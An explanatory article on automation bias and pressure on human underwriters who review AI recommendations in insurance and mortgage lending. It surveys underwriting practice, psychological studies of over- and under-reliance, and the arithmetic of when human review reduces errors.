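# Automation bias and outside pressure on human underwriters who decide with AI

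## What the underwriter decides and what the AI system contributes

An underwriter decides whether to take on another party's risk, and on what terms. An insurer takes on risk when it agrees to pay for a building if it burns down, and a lender does when it lends money that the borrower might not repay. Underwriters have worked with software for decades, and insurers and some lenders now also use large language models, AI systems trained on text that can read an application file and draft an answer to it. Usually the AI system produces a recommendation, a proposed decision or score that has no effect by itself, and an underwriter signs the final decision. Requiring a signature guards against bad recommendations only if the underwriter would notice them. One well-known reason they might not is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing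 the evidence oneself.

### A policy on a shop

Suppose a shopkeeper owns her shop building, which dates from 1966, and wants $4 million of cover for the building and its contents. Her broker fills in an application, usually on a standard form in the United States, and attaches her loss runs, which are her previous insurers' records of past claims. The underwriter adds other evidence, such as flood maps and a business-credit profile, then checks the file against the insurer's guidelines, which are written rules on which risks the company wants and on what conditions.

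Guidelines can be very specific. AXIS's *AmWINS ACCESS INSURANCE SERVICES, LLC* (2022), for example, sets rules for an intermediary that underwrites commercial policies on the insurer's behalf. The rules limit a retail account to $7.5 million in total insured value and $5 million at any one location, so the shop is within the limits. A fuse box would make it ineligible. Because the building is more than 35 years old, the owner gets replacement-cost cover (enough to rebuild new, with no deduction for age) only if an inspection confirms that the plumbing, heating and wiring were fully updated within the last 35 years.

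The same rules set the underwriter's authority, meaning the decisions that a given person may make alone. If there has been one water damage claim in the past three years, the underwriter can go ahead. A second claim requires approval from the branch's underwriting leader and a note of that approval in the file. A third sends the case up to AXIS, with evidence of repairs. Underwriters call this a referral. The referral file contains the reason for the referral, the underwriter's proposal, the application, the inspection report and the loss runs.

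According to the guidelines for staff, AXIS "does not have a complete underwriting file" and often knows too little to comment on questions that an inspection raises. So the people with the most authority over a case see the least of it directly and work from someone else's summary, as they did before AI systems wrote any of the summaries.

The decision takes effect when the underwriter binds the policy, which commits the insurer to pay for covered losses from then on. Some of the evidence may still be missing then. AXIS allows up to 45 days after binding for the inspection. If the building turns out ineligible, the intermediary has to cancel the policy within 60 days of binding, or within whatever time the state or the policy sets.

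### A mortgage

Underwriting a loan follows the same basic steps. Suppose a couple asks to borrow $320,000 against a house worth $400,000. They send payslips, tax returns and bank statements, and the lender orders a credit report and an appraisal. The underwriter checks that the documents agree with one another and calculates a few ratios. The loan is 80% of the house's value, and the couple's debt payments would be $2,700 a month, or 36% of their gross monthly income of $7,500. The lender's guidelines cap both percentages, and an application above either cap goes to someone senior or to a credit committee. The underwriter can approve the loan, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as that the couple explain a large recent deposit.

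Property insurance and mortgage underwriting differ mainly in how long the decision lasts. A property insurer can usually reconsider at renewal a year later, while a mortgage lender that has paid out the money may be bound by the loan for thirty years.

### What the AI system supplies

At the most basic level, an AI system can do much of the work of reading documents and copying the relevant details into fields. *Governing the Edge* (Singh and Bhowmick, 2026) describes a prototype for commercial insurance and breaks down a typical 40-minute submission: 10 minutes of reading, 15 of looking things up, 10 of checking rules and 5 of writing the record. The paper calls the risk decision a small part of the total, but these four tasks already add up to 40 minutes and leave no time for it. In the prototype's design, ordinary program code applies the strictest rules, such as a stop on wood-frame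 buildings over three storeys, but it can still give a wrong answer if the language model has misread the number of storeys. An underwriter who checks the rule but not the number of storeys will miss the mistake.

The risk score comes next. It is a number or a band that represents how risky the case is. Credit scores are the familiar example in lending. For commercial vehicles, Singh and Bhowmick's system separately scores the fleet (weighted 0.30), the driver (0.45) and the business operations (0.25), and then a language model merges the three scores. They concede that an auditor therefore can't reproduce the merged score by arithmetic, and they plan to merge the scores with a fixed formula instead.

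A fuller kind of assistance is the written recommendation with reasons. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, have their system, in which a second AI agent criticises the draft, give the underwriter one of three words (Bind, Decline or Refer), the supporting facts with their sources, and flags for anything unresolved. This is much more useful than a bare score. It is also more persuasive, and a wrong recommendation need not look wrong. In one of Singh and Bhowmick's test cases, a courier firm's main driver had a drunk-driving offence, a reckless-driving offence and an at-fault accident within three years. A language model working from a single prompt quoted a premium of $5,200 and never mentioned the driving record, which sat in a passage of free text. An underwriter who saw only the quote would have had nothing to object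 to. (The prototype caught that case, but over all 20 synthetic cases it reached the right decision 14 times and the single prompt 15 times, so the example is no proof that the more elaborate design is better.)

Recommendations on loans can look just as credible. Mondaq's *Prompt & Playbook Bias* describes a 2024 study in which researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's language model, test cases based on 1,000 real mortgage applications. The model's decisions matched those of the real lenders in 92.3% of cases. Yet Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants to be approved at the same rate. That gap in approval rates disappeared when the researchers instructed the model to use no bias. Matching the lenders' decisions is weak evidence that the model was right, since the lenders may have been wrong. The model's sensitivity to one line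 of instructions seems more worrying, because the person who signs may never see those instructions.

Finally, the system can decide on its own. In what insurers call straight-through processing, an application goes from intake to decision without human involvement. This suits small, similar risks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Insurance Underwriters*, an official description of the occupation, similarly says that underwriters rely on automated recommendations in simple lines of business. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, tested straight-through processing on synthetic applications for business owner policies, a standard package of cover for small firms. The system could accept an application, reject it or refer it to a person. In their view, fixed rules work well once the facts are known, and the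 language model is useful when facts are missing or buried in a rambling business description. Their most structured version looked up the guidebook, checked outside data and reviewed its own decision. It improved most over simpler versions on cases with missing information, where the danger is that the system accepts an application without support in the file.

### Where the person signs

In Roy and Singh's design, the underwriter signs after the AI system makes its recommendation and before the decision enters the official record. The underwriter can accept, modify or override the recommendation, where an override is any human decision that departs from it. Nothing binds the insurer until the underwriter decides. The underwriter therefore holds final responsibility, meaning both the authority to make the binding decision and the duty to answer for it. Whether the law requires the underwriter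 to do more than click is a separate question.

With straight-through processing, nobody signs off on the individual case. People make their decision earlier, when they approve the rules and set the threshold for referral. Singh and Bhowmick's system refers a case to a person if it breaks a strict rule or if the system's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls below 0.80. If the system is wrong about a case that breaks no strict rule, and its confidence is at least 0.80, no underwriter sees the case and can correct the error. Referred cases reach the underwriter with a proposed action attached.

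### Two ways to be wrong

An underwriter can accept a bad risk or refuse a good one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes both errors from the company's side, as taking on too much risk or approving too few applications, but the applicant also has a stake in the decision.

An insurer that accepts a bad risk pays the claims, and its other customers may later pay higher premiums. A lender that accepts one loses money, and the borrower may lose the house. When either refuses a good risk, the company misses out on a modest profit, and the applicant goes without the cover or loan or pays more for it elsewhere.

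A lender loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. Suppose a default costs it $90,000 and a repaid loan earns it $10,000. If the chance of default is p, the loan is worth making only if 90,000 × p is less than 10,000 × (1 − p), which means p must be under 10%. One default cancels the earnings from nine repaid loans, which gives the lender a decent reason for caution, but this calculation leaves out any harm a refusal does to the applicant.

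Acceptance errors come to light late and unreliably. Suppose a sound building has a 1% chance of a serious fire each year and a badly wired one has a 3% chance. In a given year, about 97 out of 100 badly wired buildings will have no serious fire, and the underwriters who accepted them will look no worse than others. After ten years, about 26% of the badly wired buildings will have had at least one serious fire, compared with about 10% of the sound ones. So neither a single fire nor ten years without one shows whether the underwriter made the right decision. An inspection soon after binding is worthwhile because it can reveal some mistakes within weeks.

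When an underwriter wrongly refuses an applicant, the mistake usually goes undiscovered. A refused shopkeeper takes her business elsewhere, and the insurer has no claims record for a building it did not insure. A lender is slightly more likely to discover the mistake, because credit bureau records may later show that the applicant repaid another lender.

Roy and Singh could count both kinds of error in a test of 500 cases only because experienced underwriters had settled the right answer to each case beforehand. Adding the critic reduced the number of risky cases their system would have bound from 18 to 5, and wrong refusals from about 2% of all cases to 1%. An insurer normally has no such answers to check against, which makes it hard to judge an AI system, or the human checking it, by results. Wrong refusals are especially hard to detect because the insurer doesn't see how the cases it refuses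 turn out.

### How far insurers use AI in 2026

Two recent surveys cover this subject, and both come from organizations with an interest in it. The company hyperexponential, which sells underwriting software, commissioned the research firm Coleman Parkes to survey 350 senior commercial underwriters in June 2026, 57% in the United States and 43% in Britain. It published the results that September in *Underwriters say losing senior judgment is their biggest fear* (2026). The sample ranges from chief underwriting officers to senior and lead underwriters, and excludes juniors.

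In hyperexponential's *Underwriting Edge Report 2026* (2026), 51% of respondents said AI had delivered its most meaningful value so far by saving time on manual administration, 25% by automating steps in the workflow, and 21% by improving the quality of decisions, while 3% said it had delivered none. The company's press release turned this into a claim that only 21% think AI has improved decision quality. Rosanes (2026) made the same claim in *Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions*, a trade-press article that otherwise carefully warns readers of the vendor's commercial interest. The shares add up to 100%, which suggests that each respondent picked one answer, so someone who chose time savings may also think that decisions have improved.

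For every task in the survey, the most popular arrangement was "AI suggests, I approve". Only 12% of senior and lead underwriters felt that AI was fully integrated into their work, against 29% of chief underwriting officers, so a board that asks its executives about integration may hear a more favourable account than its underwriters would give. And 40% named AI deciding too early, to the detriment of craft, among their top concerns. These findings suit a vendor that markets its product as support for human judgment. They may still be true, but a second source would help.

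EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) is partly that second source. EIOPA, the European Union's authority for insurance and occupational pensions, wants to know what supervised firms are doing, and those firms have some reason to present themselves as careful. It launched the survey in May 2025 (EIOPA, 2025), and 347 insurers in 25 countries answered. Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, which produces text or images, but most were still trying it out (EIOPA, 2026). Internal tools, which include underwriting assistants, data extraction and email drafting, made up 64% of the uses that insurers described.

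Systems that act with some independence made up only 84 of 957 uses, mostly in early development, according to *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. It reports that wider adoption in core areas such as underwriting is expected in three to five years. In *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, Mitton and Smith (2026) read the answers as showing that a "human in the loop" remains a core principle. EIOPA asked only about generative AI, so its figures exclude older statistical scoring models, and neither survey covers lenders. Still, both surveys indicate that in 2026 AI in commercial and European insurance mostly assists a person who decides. S&P Global (2026) reported a similar impression from an insurance technology conference in London, where the persuasive products organised information for underwriters and did not replace them.

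Mike Maletsky, a vice president at the specialty insurer Hiscox, says in *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human* (Davis, 2026) that "an underwriter saying yes or no" is paramount. He also says that AI tools help the company handle more business and provide faster quotes without extra staff. If so, each underwriter has more decisions to make.

### How the human check can fail

After a long run of good recommendations, an underwriter may trust the AI system too much and stop looking for the detail that would show the next one to be wrong. Even a careful underwriter who trusts nothing can miss errors when there are too many files to read. Under pressure from a manager, a sales target or a valued broker, an underwriter may see an error and sign anyway. A fraudster may also deceive an underwriter into approving something in good faith, for example by forging a document or impersonating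 a colleague.

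## Automation bias and how it differs from justified trust

An underwriter can accept a wrong recommendation without showing automation bias, because sometimes the file contains nothing that would have led anyone to a better decision. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) therefore makes contrary evidence part of the definition. The evidence must be accessible, meaning that someone with the expertise the job requires could, with proper effort, recognise that it conflicts with the recommendation.

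If the file on the shop from 1966 includes an electrician's letter that mentions a fuse box, and the underwriter still accepts a recommendation to bind, that fits the definition of automation bias. If the fuse box comes to light only in an inspection six weeks after binding, the underwriter made a mistake without any bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload, and deference caused by institutional incentives instead of trust in the system. These exclusions matter because teaching underwriters to be sceptical won't help much if they have no time to read the file or fear what will happen when they disagree.

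### Errors of commission and omission

An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning, even though other information showed a problem.

Suppose the AI system reports that the shop's owner replaced all the wiring in 2005, and recommends replacement-cost cover. According to an inspection report in the same file, she replaced only the plumbing. An underwriter who grants the cover makes an error of commission. Now suppose the wiring is fine, but the loss runs list three water damage claims in three years, so AXIS's rules require a referral to AXIS. If the system flags nothing and the underwriter binds the policy without referring it, the underwriter makes an error of omission.

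In underwriting, one recommendation can lead to both errors. In Singh and Bhowmick's test, the language model that quoted $5,200 for the courier firm got the price wrong and left out the driver's record. Omissions may be harder to catch, because a wrong statement gives the underwriter something to check. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total, offers some support for this. In experiments by Matzen and colleagues, people had more trouble noticing targets the AI had missed than noticing its false alarms. When 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, the more experienced ones made fewer errors of commission, but errors of omission were about equally common at every level of experience.

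### An experiment with a faulty flight aid

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the symbol on the map passed a marker, they had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events, about one every 40 seconds.

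Half of the students also had an automated aid that alerted them to events and gave instructions. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the instruments were always accurate, so students who checked the instruments had all the information they needed to avoid an error.

Students with the aid failed to respond to the six events it missed 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of these, and almost a quarter followed all six.

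Yet students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. The gain came from the 88 events on which the aid was right. An insurer that looked only at overall accuracy would correctly conclude that such a system was working well, but its underwriters could still have become much worse at catching the system's errors.

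The aid's warnings and instructions were each 94% reliable, but the students' average estimates were 81% and 82%. They still followed it too often, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people over-rely on a system because they overestimate its accuracy. Errors of commission were more common among students who felt that the aid made them more accurate and among those who felt that it took over responsibility for the monitoring (correlations between 0.59 and 0.66).

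These were students pressing buttons for course credit, and underwriters have more expertise and more time per decision. But expertise didn't protect the pilots in a related test described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). During simulated flights, an alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the alert alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. An insurer that asks its underwriters whether they check recommendations may likewise get sincere but unreliable answers.

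### Why people accept wrong recommendations

Checking takes effort and usually turns up nothing. Suppose a proper check takes 15 minutes and the AI system is wrong on 5% of files. An underwriter who checks every file spends five hours for each error in the files, or 25 hours if the system is wrong on only 1%. The underwriter may understandably begin to treat the recommendation as a substitute for the check. Psychologists call people who avoid mental effort in this way cognitive misers. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Romeo and Conti summarise, found that people are more likely to trust a system unduly when its output is harder to verify. If that holds for underwriting, underwriters will rely on the recommendation most when files are long and messy.

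People may also treat the computer as an authority. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing a record of the stranger's earlier choices. Among players who judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Jovchevski and colleagues report that advice labelled as a human expert's had no significant effect, so the AI label seems to account for much of the effect. Some knowledge of AI isn't enough to prevent this. Romeo and Conti include a study of 9,000 people in which those with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it the most, while those with the most knowledge relied on it about as much as they should.

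Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people also loaf when they use a computer, because people work less hard in a group than alone and a computer can count as a member of the group. This fits her experiment, in which errors correlated with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that automation bias largely results from how people divide limited attention. When a system is right many times in a row, its user comes to trust it and turns to other work. The user then looks at the underlying evidence less often, or looks without taking it in, and misses the next error. In underwriting, this habit may go uncorrected for years because most bad risks cause no loss in any given year. Error-free runs can also be long. If a system is wrong on 1% of files, an underwriter has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in the next 100.

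Jovchevski and colleagues, citing Parasuraman and Manzey, write that automation bias is stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis, and stronger when the user isn't told how confident the system is in each case. By that standard, the single word "Bind" is riskier than a well-organised summary of the file. Divided attention doesn't fully explain the bias, since Lyell and Coiera found it even in people who had only one task.

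Finally, people lose skills that they don't practise. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves the operators of industrial plants to step in when something goes wrong. This takes more skill than routine running, but the operators no longer get the routine practice that maintains their skill. An underwriter who has never priced a delivery fleet from scratch may not realise that $5,200 is too low a price for a fleet whose main driver has a drunk-driving offence.

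The evidence on experience is consistent with this. When the AI was wrong, inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram study were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25%, and highly experienced ones 46%. Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more often than right. The study compared beginners with experts, so it didn't measure how quickly an expert's skill declines over years of working with an AI system.

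### When the recommendation comes with reasons

Many AI systems in underwriting now write out their reasons, but this may not make errors easier to spot. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar kind of explanation on people predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. A conventional statistical model gave them recommendations, which were right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. Some participants also read an analysis by OpenAI's GPT-4 of how each fact about the person supported the recommendation. Reading it did not significantly improve their decisions, whether the points appeared one at a time or all together.

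The result is less surprising given what the researchers asked GPT-4 to do. Their instructions told it to explain how the facts supported the recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. The instructions also described the study as "aimed at enhancing human trust in AI system advice". An insurer that asks a language model to justify a decision to decline will likewise get a justification for declining. Newer models than GPT-4 write better analyses, but if the instruction stays the same, they may simply be more persuasive when the recommendation is wrong. (In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which parts of the analysis to show, and participants became more accurate and less over-reliant. So the reasons can help, depending on which ones people see.)

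Romeo and Conti similarly conclude from the wider literature that explanations often make people trust a system more without making their decisions more accurate. Even an explanation of why a system fails can increase trust in it. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, people trusted an automated aid more after learning why it might err, even though the researchers had told them it made twice as many errors as they did.

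### Complacency, anchoring and selective adherence

Complacency is a failure to monitor. Researchers usually measure it by comparing how many malfunctions people miss when a system does the work with how many they miss when they do it by hand. Romeo and Conti treat complacency and automation bias as the same thing, and Parasuraman and Manzey see a large overlap. Distinguishing them is still useful because complacency can begin before it causes a wrong decision. An underwriter who stops opening the loss runs is complacent from that day on, but this leads to no wrong decision until a file arrives in which the loss runs contradict the recommendation.

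Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, where the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where the person looks at it and follows the system anyway. A 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues gives an idea of how common the strong kind is. 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, on their own and with AI assistance. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own view for a conflicting AI recommendation. The switch improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with an error in 38. Those 38 errors made up 7% of the assisted estimates, but more than half of the switches. Requiring an underwriter to open every document would help with weak automation bias but do little about the strong kind.

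Anchoring is the pull of the first figure someone sees, whether that figure is last year's premium or an AI's quote. Suppose an underwriter would have charged the courier firm $9,000, sees the AI's quote of $5,200 and raises it to $6,000. The insurer's records will show an override, which a reader might take as proof of independent judgment. In a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues, people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with an AI's wrong assessment if they saw it before forming their own. The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses also matters. In a 2022 study by Nourani and colleagues, those who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors.

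Selective adherence means following advice that fits one's prejudices and resisting advice that doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) had participants decide whether to renew teachers' contracts with the help of algorithmic scores. Among teachers with similarly low scores, participants were more inclined to end the contracts of those with Moroccan-sounding names than those with Dutch names. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias. In two other studies, one with police officers and one on mental health diagnosis, people also mainly accepted recommendations that agreed with what they already thought.

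Romeo and Conti reply that these three studies don't account for people who distrust an AI system but follow it anyway, such as the radiologists in a 2021 experiment who rated AI advice as worse than human advice but still relied on it. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that the three studies are wrong about their own participants. Selective adherence would also be easy to overlook in lending, because a loan underwriter who questions the system's approvals of Black applicants but accepts its refusals could still have an ordinary override rate. If the system requires higher credit scores from Black applicants, as GPT-4 Turbo did in the study of mortgage applications, this underwriter would correct none of its unfair refusals and would add more by overturning approvals.

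The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms the person rejecting it. This leads to under-reliance, which means rejecting correct recommendations.

### Deferring to a better judge

It can be reasonable to follow a system instead of one's own judgment. Nobody expects a mortgage underwriter to redo the division when the system reports that $320,000 is 80% of $400,000. Jovchevski and colleagues say human intervention may even be undesirable where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on a task people can't verify.

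Jovchevski and colleagues give an example from lending of deference going wrong. A loan officer considers a small business whose income is irregular for legitimate reasons. He thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy, but he isn't confident. The AI system labels the applicant high-risk. He knows its training data contained too few people with gig-economy incomes, yet he defers to it because it has generally been accurate in his experience. They say that if the decision proves incorrect, we can call it biased, however little confidence he had in his own judgment.

 

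The outcome of a single loan proves little, but the point about the training data is strong. The officer's good experience with the system came mostly from other kinds of borrowers. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time over all files and the officer 85%, but on gig-economy files the system is right 60% of the time and the officer 75%. Then he should usually defer to the system, but not on gig-economy files. Confidence also matters if it tracks accuracy, because an officer who knows which of his judgments are shaky can better tell when to defer. Trust is justified when the system is more accurate than the officer on that kind of file and nothing in the file suggests that it has misread the case.

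### Measuring over-reliance

The most common measure in the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed is how often people agree with wrong recommendations. This number overstates the system's influence, because some people would have made the same mistake without it. Suppose underwriters accept 40 out of 100 wrong recommendations. If similar underwriters without AI reach the same wrong decision on 30 of the same 100 files, the recommendations account for only about 10 of the 40 errors, but if they do so on only 2, the recommendations account for about 38.

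In an early aviation study, Mosier and colleagues reported in 1992 that 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist prompted them to, while 25% made the same error with a paper checklist. The automated checklist therefore raised the error rate by 50 percentage points.

Researchers can measure what people decide unaided by giving the same files to a separate group without the recommendation, or by having each person decide once before seeing it and once after. The second method needs fewer people and lets researchers see exactly who changed their mind. But it makes everyone read the file first, whereas on an ordinary working day an underwriter might rely on the recommendation without doing so. This method can detect strong automation bias but will miss much of the weak kind.

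*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection to counting accepted errors. The count doesn't distinguish between following the system too often and following it the right number of times but on the wrong files. The paper defines a person's reliance as the probability of choosing the system's recommendation when it differs from the person's own decision, and compares this with the reliance of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information.

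Suppose an underwriter and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no decisions. The system is right on 70 and the underwriter on 30, and each file contains enough evidence to show which one is right. An ideal decision-maker would follow the system on those 70 files and get all 100 decisions right. The underwriter also follows the system 70 times, but picks the files at random. On average, 49 of these decisions will be right, along with 9 of the 30 on which the underwriter goes against the system. That makes 58 right decisions, compared with 70 for someone who always follows the system.

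Counting accepted errors would show 21 cases of over-reliance, and a manager might respond by telling the underwriter to trust the system less. That would lead to worse decisions, because if the underwriter followed the system on a random 50 files, only 50 decisions would be right. Guo and colleagues call this kind of loss "discrimination loss", and the remedy is better evidence about which recommendations are wrong.

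### When review reduces errors

Two rates determine whether human review reduces errors. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer changes to a wrong decision. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 files and is wrong on 50. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% corrects 30 of the 50 and misses 20. With a false override rate of 2%, the same reviewer also changes 19 of the 950 right recommendations to wrong decisions. That leaves 39 errors, 11 fewer than without review.

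Now suppose automation bias has reduced the catch rate to 20%. The reviewer leaves 40 errors and still adds 19, for a total of 59, which is more than the 50 the insurer would have had by accepting every recommendation unread.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors left | Errors added | Total after review | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 | 50 |
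| 5% | 20% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 59 | 50 |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 4 | about 20 | about 24 | 10 |

The general condition is easy to derive. Call the AI's error rate e, the catch rate c and the false override rate f. For each file, the review removes e × c errors on average and adds (1 − e) × f. It helps if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f, which is the same as

c / f > (1 − e) / e.

With an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The reviewer who catches 60% of errors passes with a ratio of 60/2, or 30, while the one who catches 20% fails with a ratio of 10. With an error rate of 1%, the ratio has to exceed 99, so even the better reviewer does harm. To improve on that system, this reviewer would have to spoil fewer than 6 of the 990 right recommendations in every 1,000. A more accurate AI system is therefore harder to improve by review, and it also produces longer runs of correct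 outputs, during which the reviewer may stop paying attention.

An insurer can't calculate either of these rates from its override statistics. It needs files for which someone has independently established the right answer. Of 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer in the first row of the table overrides 19 that were right and accepts 20 that were wrong. Yet the reviewer's override rate of 4.9% (49 overrides) nearly matches the system's 5% error rate.

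The condition also gives every error equal weight. The lender from earlier loses $90,000 on a default and earns $10,000 on a repaid loan. Suppose all 50 wrong recommendations approve loans that will default, and every false override refuses a loan that would have been repaid. The reviewer with a catch rate of only 20% then prevents 10 defaults, saving $900,000, and refuses 19 good loans, losing $190,000. The review increases the number of errors from 50 to 59 but leaves the lender $710,000 better off. With these costs, the ratio of catch rate to false override rate needs to exceed only about 2.1 instead of 19. The calculation leaves out the reviewer's pay and, as before, any harm to refused applicants.

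## What experiments with lending and insurance professionals show

In two experiments, lending professionals mostly gave an AI system's recommendations too little weight and would have made better decisions by following them more often. Pilots and radiologists, by contrast, often follow automated advice into mistakes. An insurer or lender that guards only against over-reliance would miss the problem of under-reliance. However, both experiments were much better suited to detecting under-reliance, so they are weak evidence that underwriters are safe from over-reliance.

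### Bankers choosing between borrowers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight stops an AI system from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which involved 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and could repay any amount from 0 to 300. The average repayment was 108. The applicants also added up numbers for five minutes, so that human resources staff could decide whether to hire them for that task.

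Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Each applicant's file listed gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. A banker's pay depended on how much one of the chosen applicants had repaid, and averaged €4.40.

About a third of the professionals chose without help. The rest saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system did not use gender or nationality to make its predictions. The "generic" system used both and gave better grades to men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told these professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

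When the applicants' overall grades differed by two steps, the strongest possible recommendation, the professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result would have been the same if 10% of them had always followed the recommendation and the rest had chosen at random. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair system more often, but the professionals followed both systems about equally.

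The Commission's summaries give different impressions of this result. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says they were "just as likely to follow" advice from either system, which could suggest that they followed it often. The full report shows that the two systems had similar influence and that neither had much. "Ignored" goes slightly too far, though, because after the researchers accounted for applicants' characteristics, a better grade still made people more likely to choose an applicant.

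The bankers lost points by ignoring the advice. Their chosen applicants repaid an average of 109 points without AI, 107 with the fair system and 110 with the generic one. If the bankers had followed every recommendation, they would have received 115 points with the fair system and 120 with the generic one. These gaps may overstate how much such a system would help a real bank, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 applicants and had no separate group to test them on. The bankers without AI also did no better than random choice, so the task may have drawn little on their knowledge of lending.

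### A small influence can still discriminate

Without AI, the professionals as a group favoured women and Germans, although the bankers showed no clear preference for either. The generic system shifted choices towards men and Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the shift towards men inconsistently. They write in their executive summary that the system introduced a bias against women, but in their results chapter that it reduced an existing bias against men. Either way, the professionals rejected most of the system's useful advice, yet some of its bias still affected their choices. A slight bias in the same direction on every file can add up to discrimination even if it rarely changes the outcome of any one case.

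Knowing about the bias didn't seem to help. Professionals who used the fair system rated it no fairer than the others rated the generic one, despite the researchers' explanations. People who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. "Algorithm aversion" doesn't quite fit, because the professionals never learned of any mistakes by the AI. "Under-reliance" describes the result without assuming a cause. Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that they may have under-relied on the AI because they thought they were better at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview. They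 also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

### Loan specialists and a risk score

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, ran an experiment closer to underwriting. They recruited about 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors in the United States, with an average of 12 years of experience. The 149 who completed the main task reviewed simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, an international consumer lender, and approved or denied each one.

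Home Credit's records showed which borrowers had paid on time, so every decision had a known right answer. Specialists earned $0.10 for each correct decision, whether they approved a borrower who had paid on time or denied one who hadn't. They also received a fixed fee of $16 to $40.

Each application showed the loan amount, the regular payment, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three outside credit scores. The researchers also trained an AI model on Home Credit's data to estimate an applicant's percentage chance of paying on time. The model had access to everything the specialists saw and more.

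After ten practice decisions, each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The full AI score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The yes-or-no signal at 50 beat unaided judgment by 6 percentage points and the full score by 4. When Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for differences between the applications people happened to see, the advantage over the full score fell to about 3 points but remained statistically significant. The full score's advantage over unaided judgment could have been due to chance. The specialists took 43 seconds per application with the signal at 50, about 7% less than with the full score.

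These results look less impressive when compared with two simple rules. Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, only slightly less often than unaided specialists with years of experience. Approving every applicant with a score above 50 and rejecting the rest would have been right 82% of the time.

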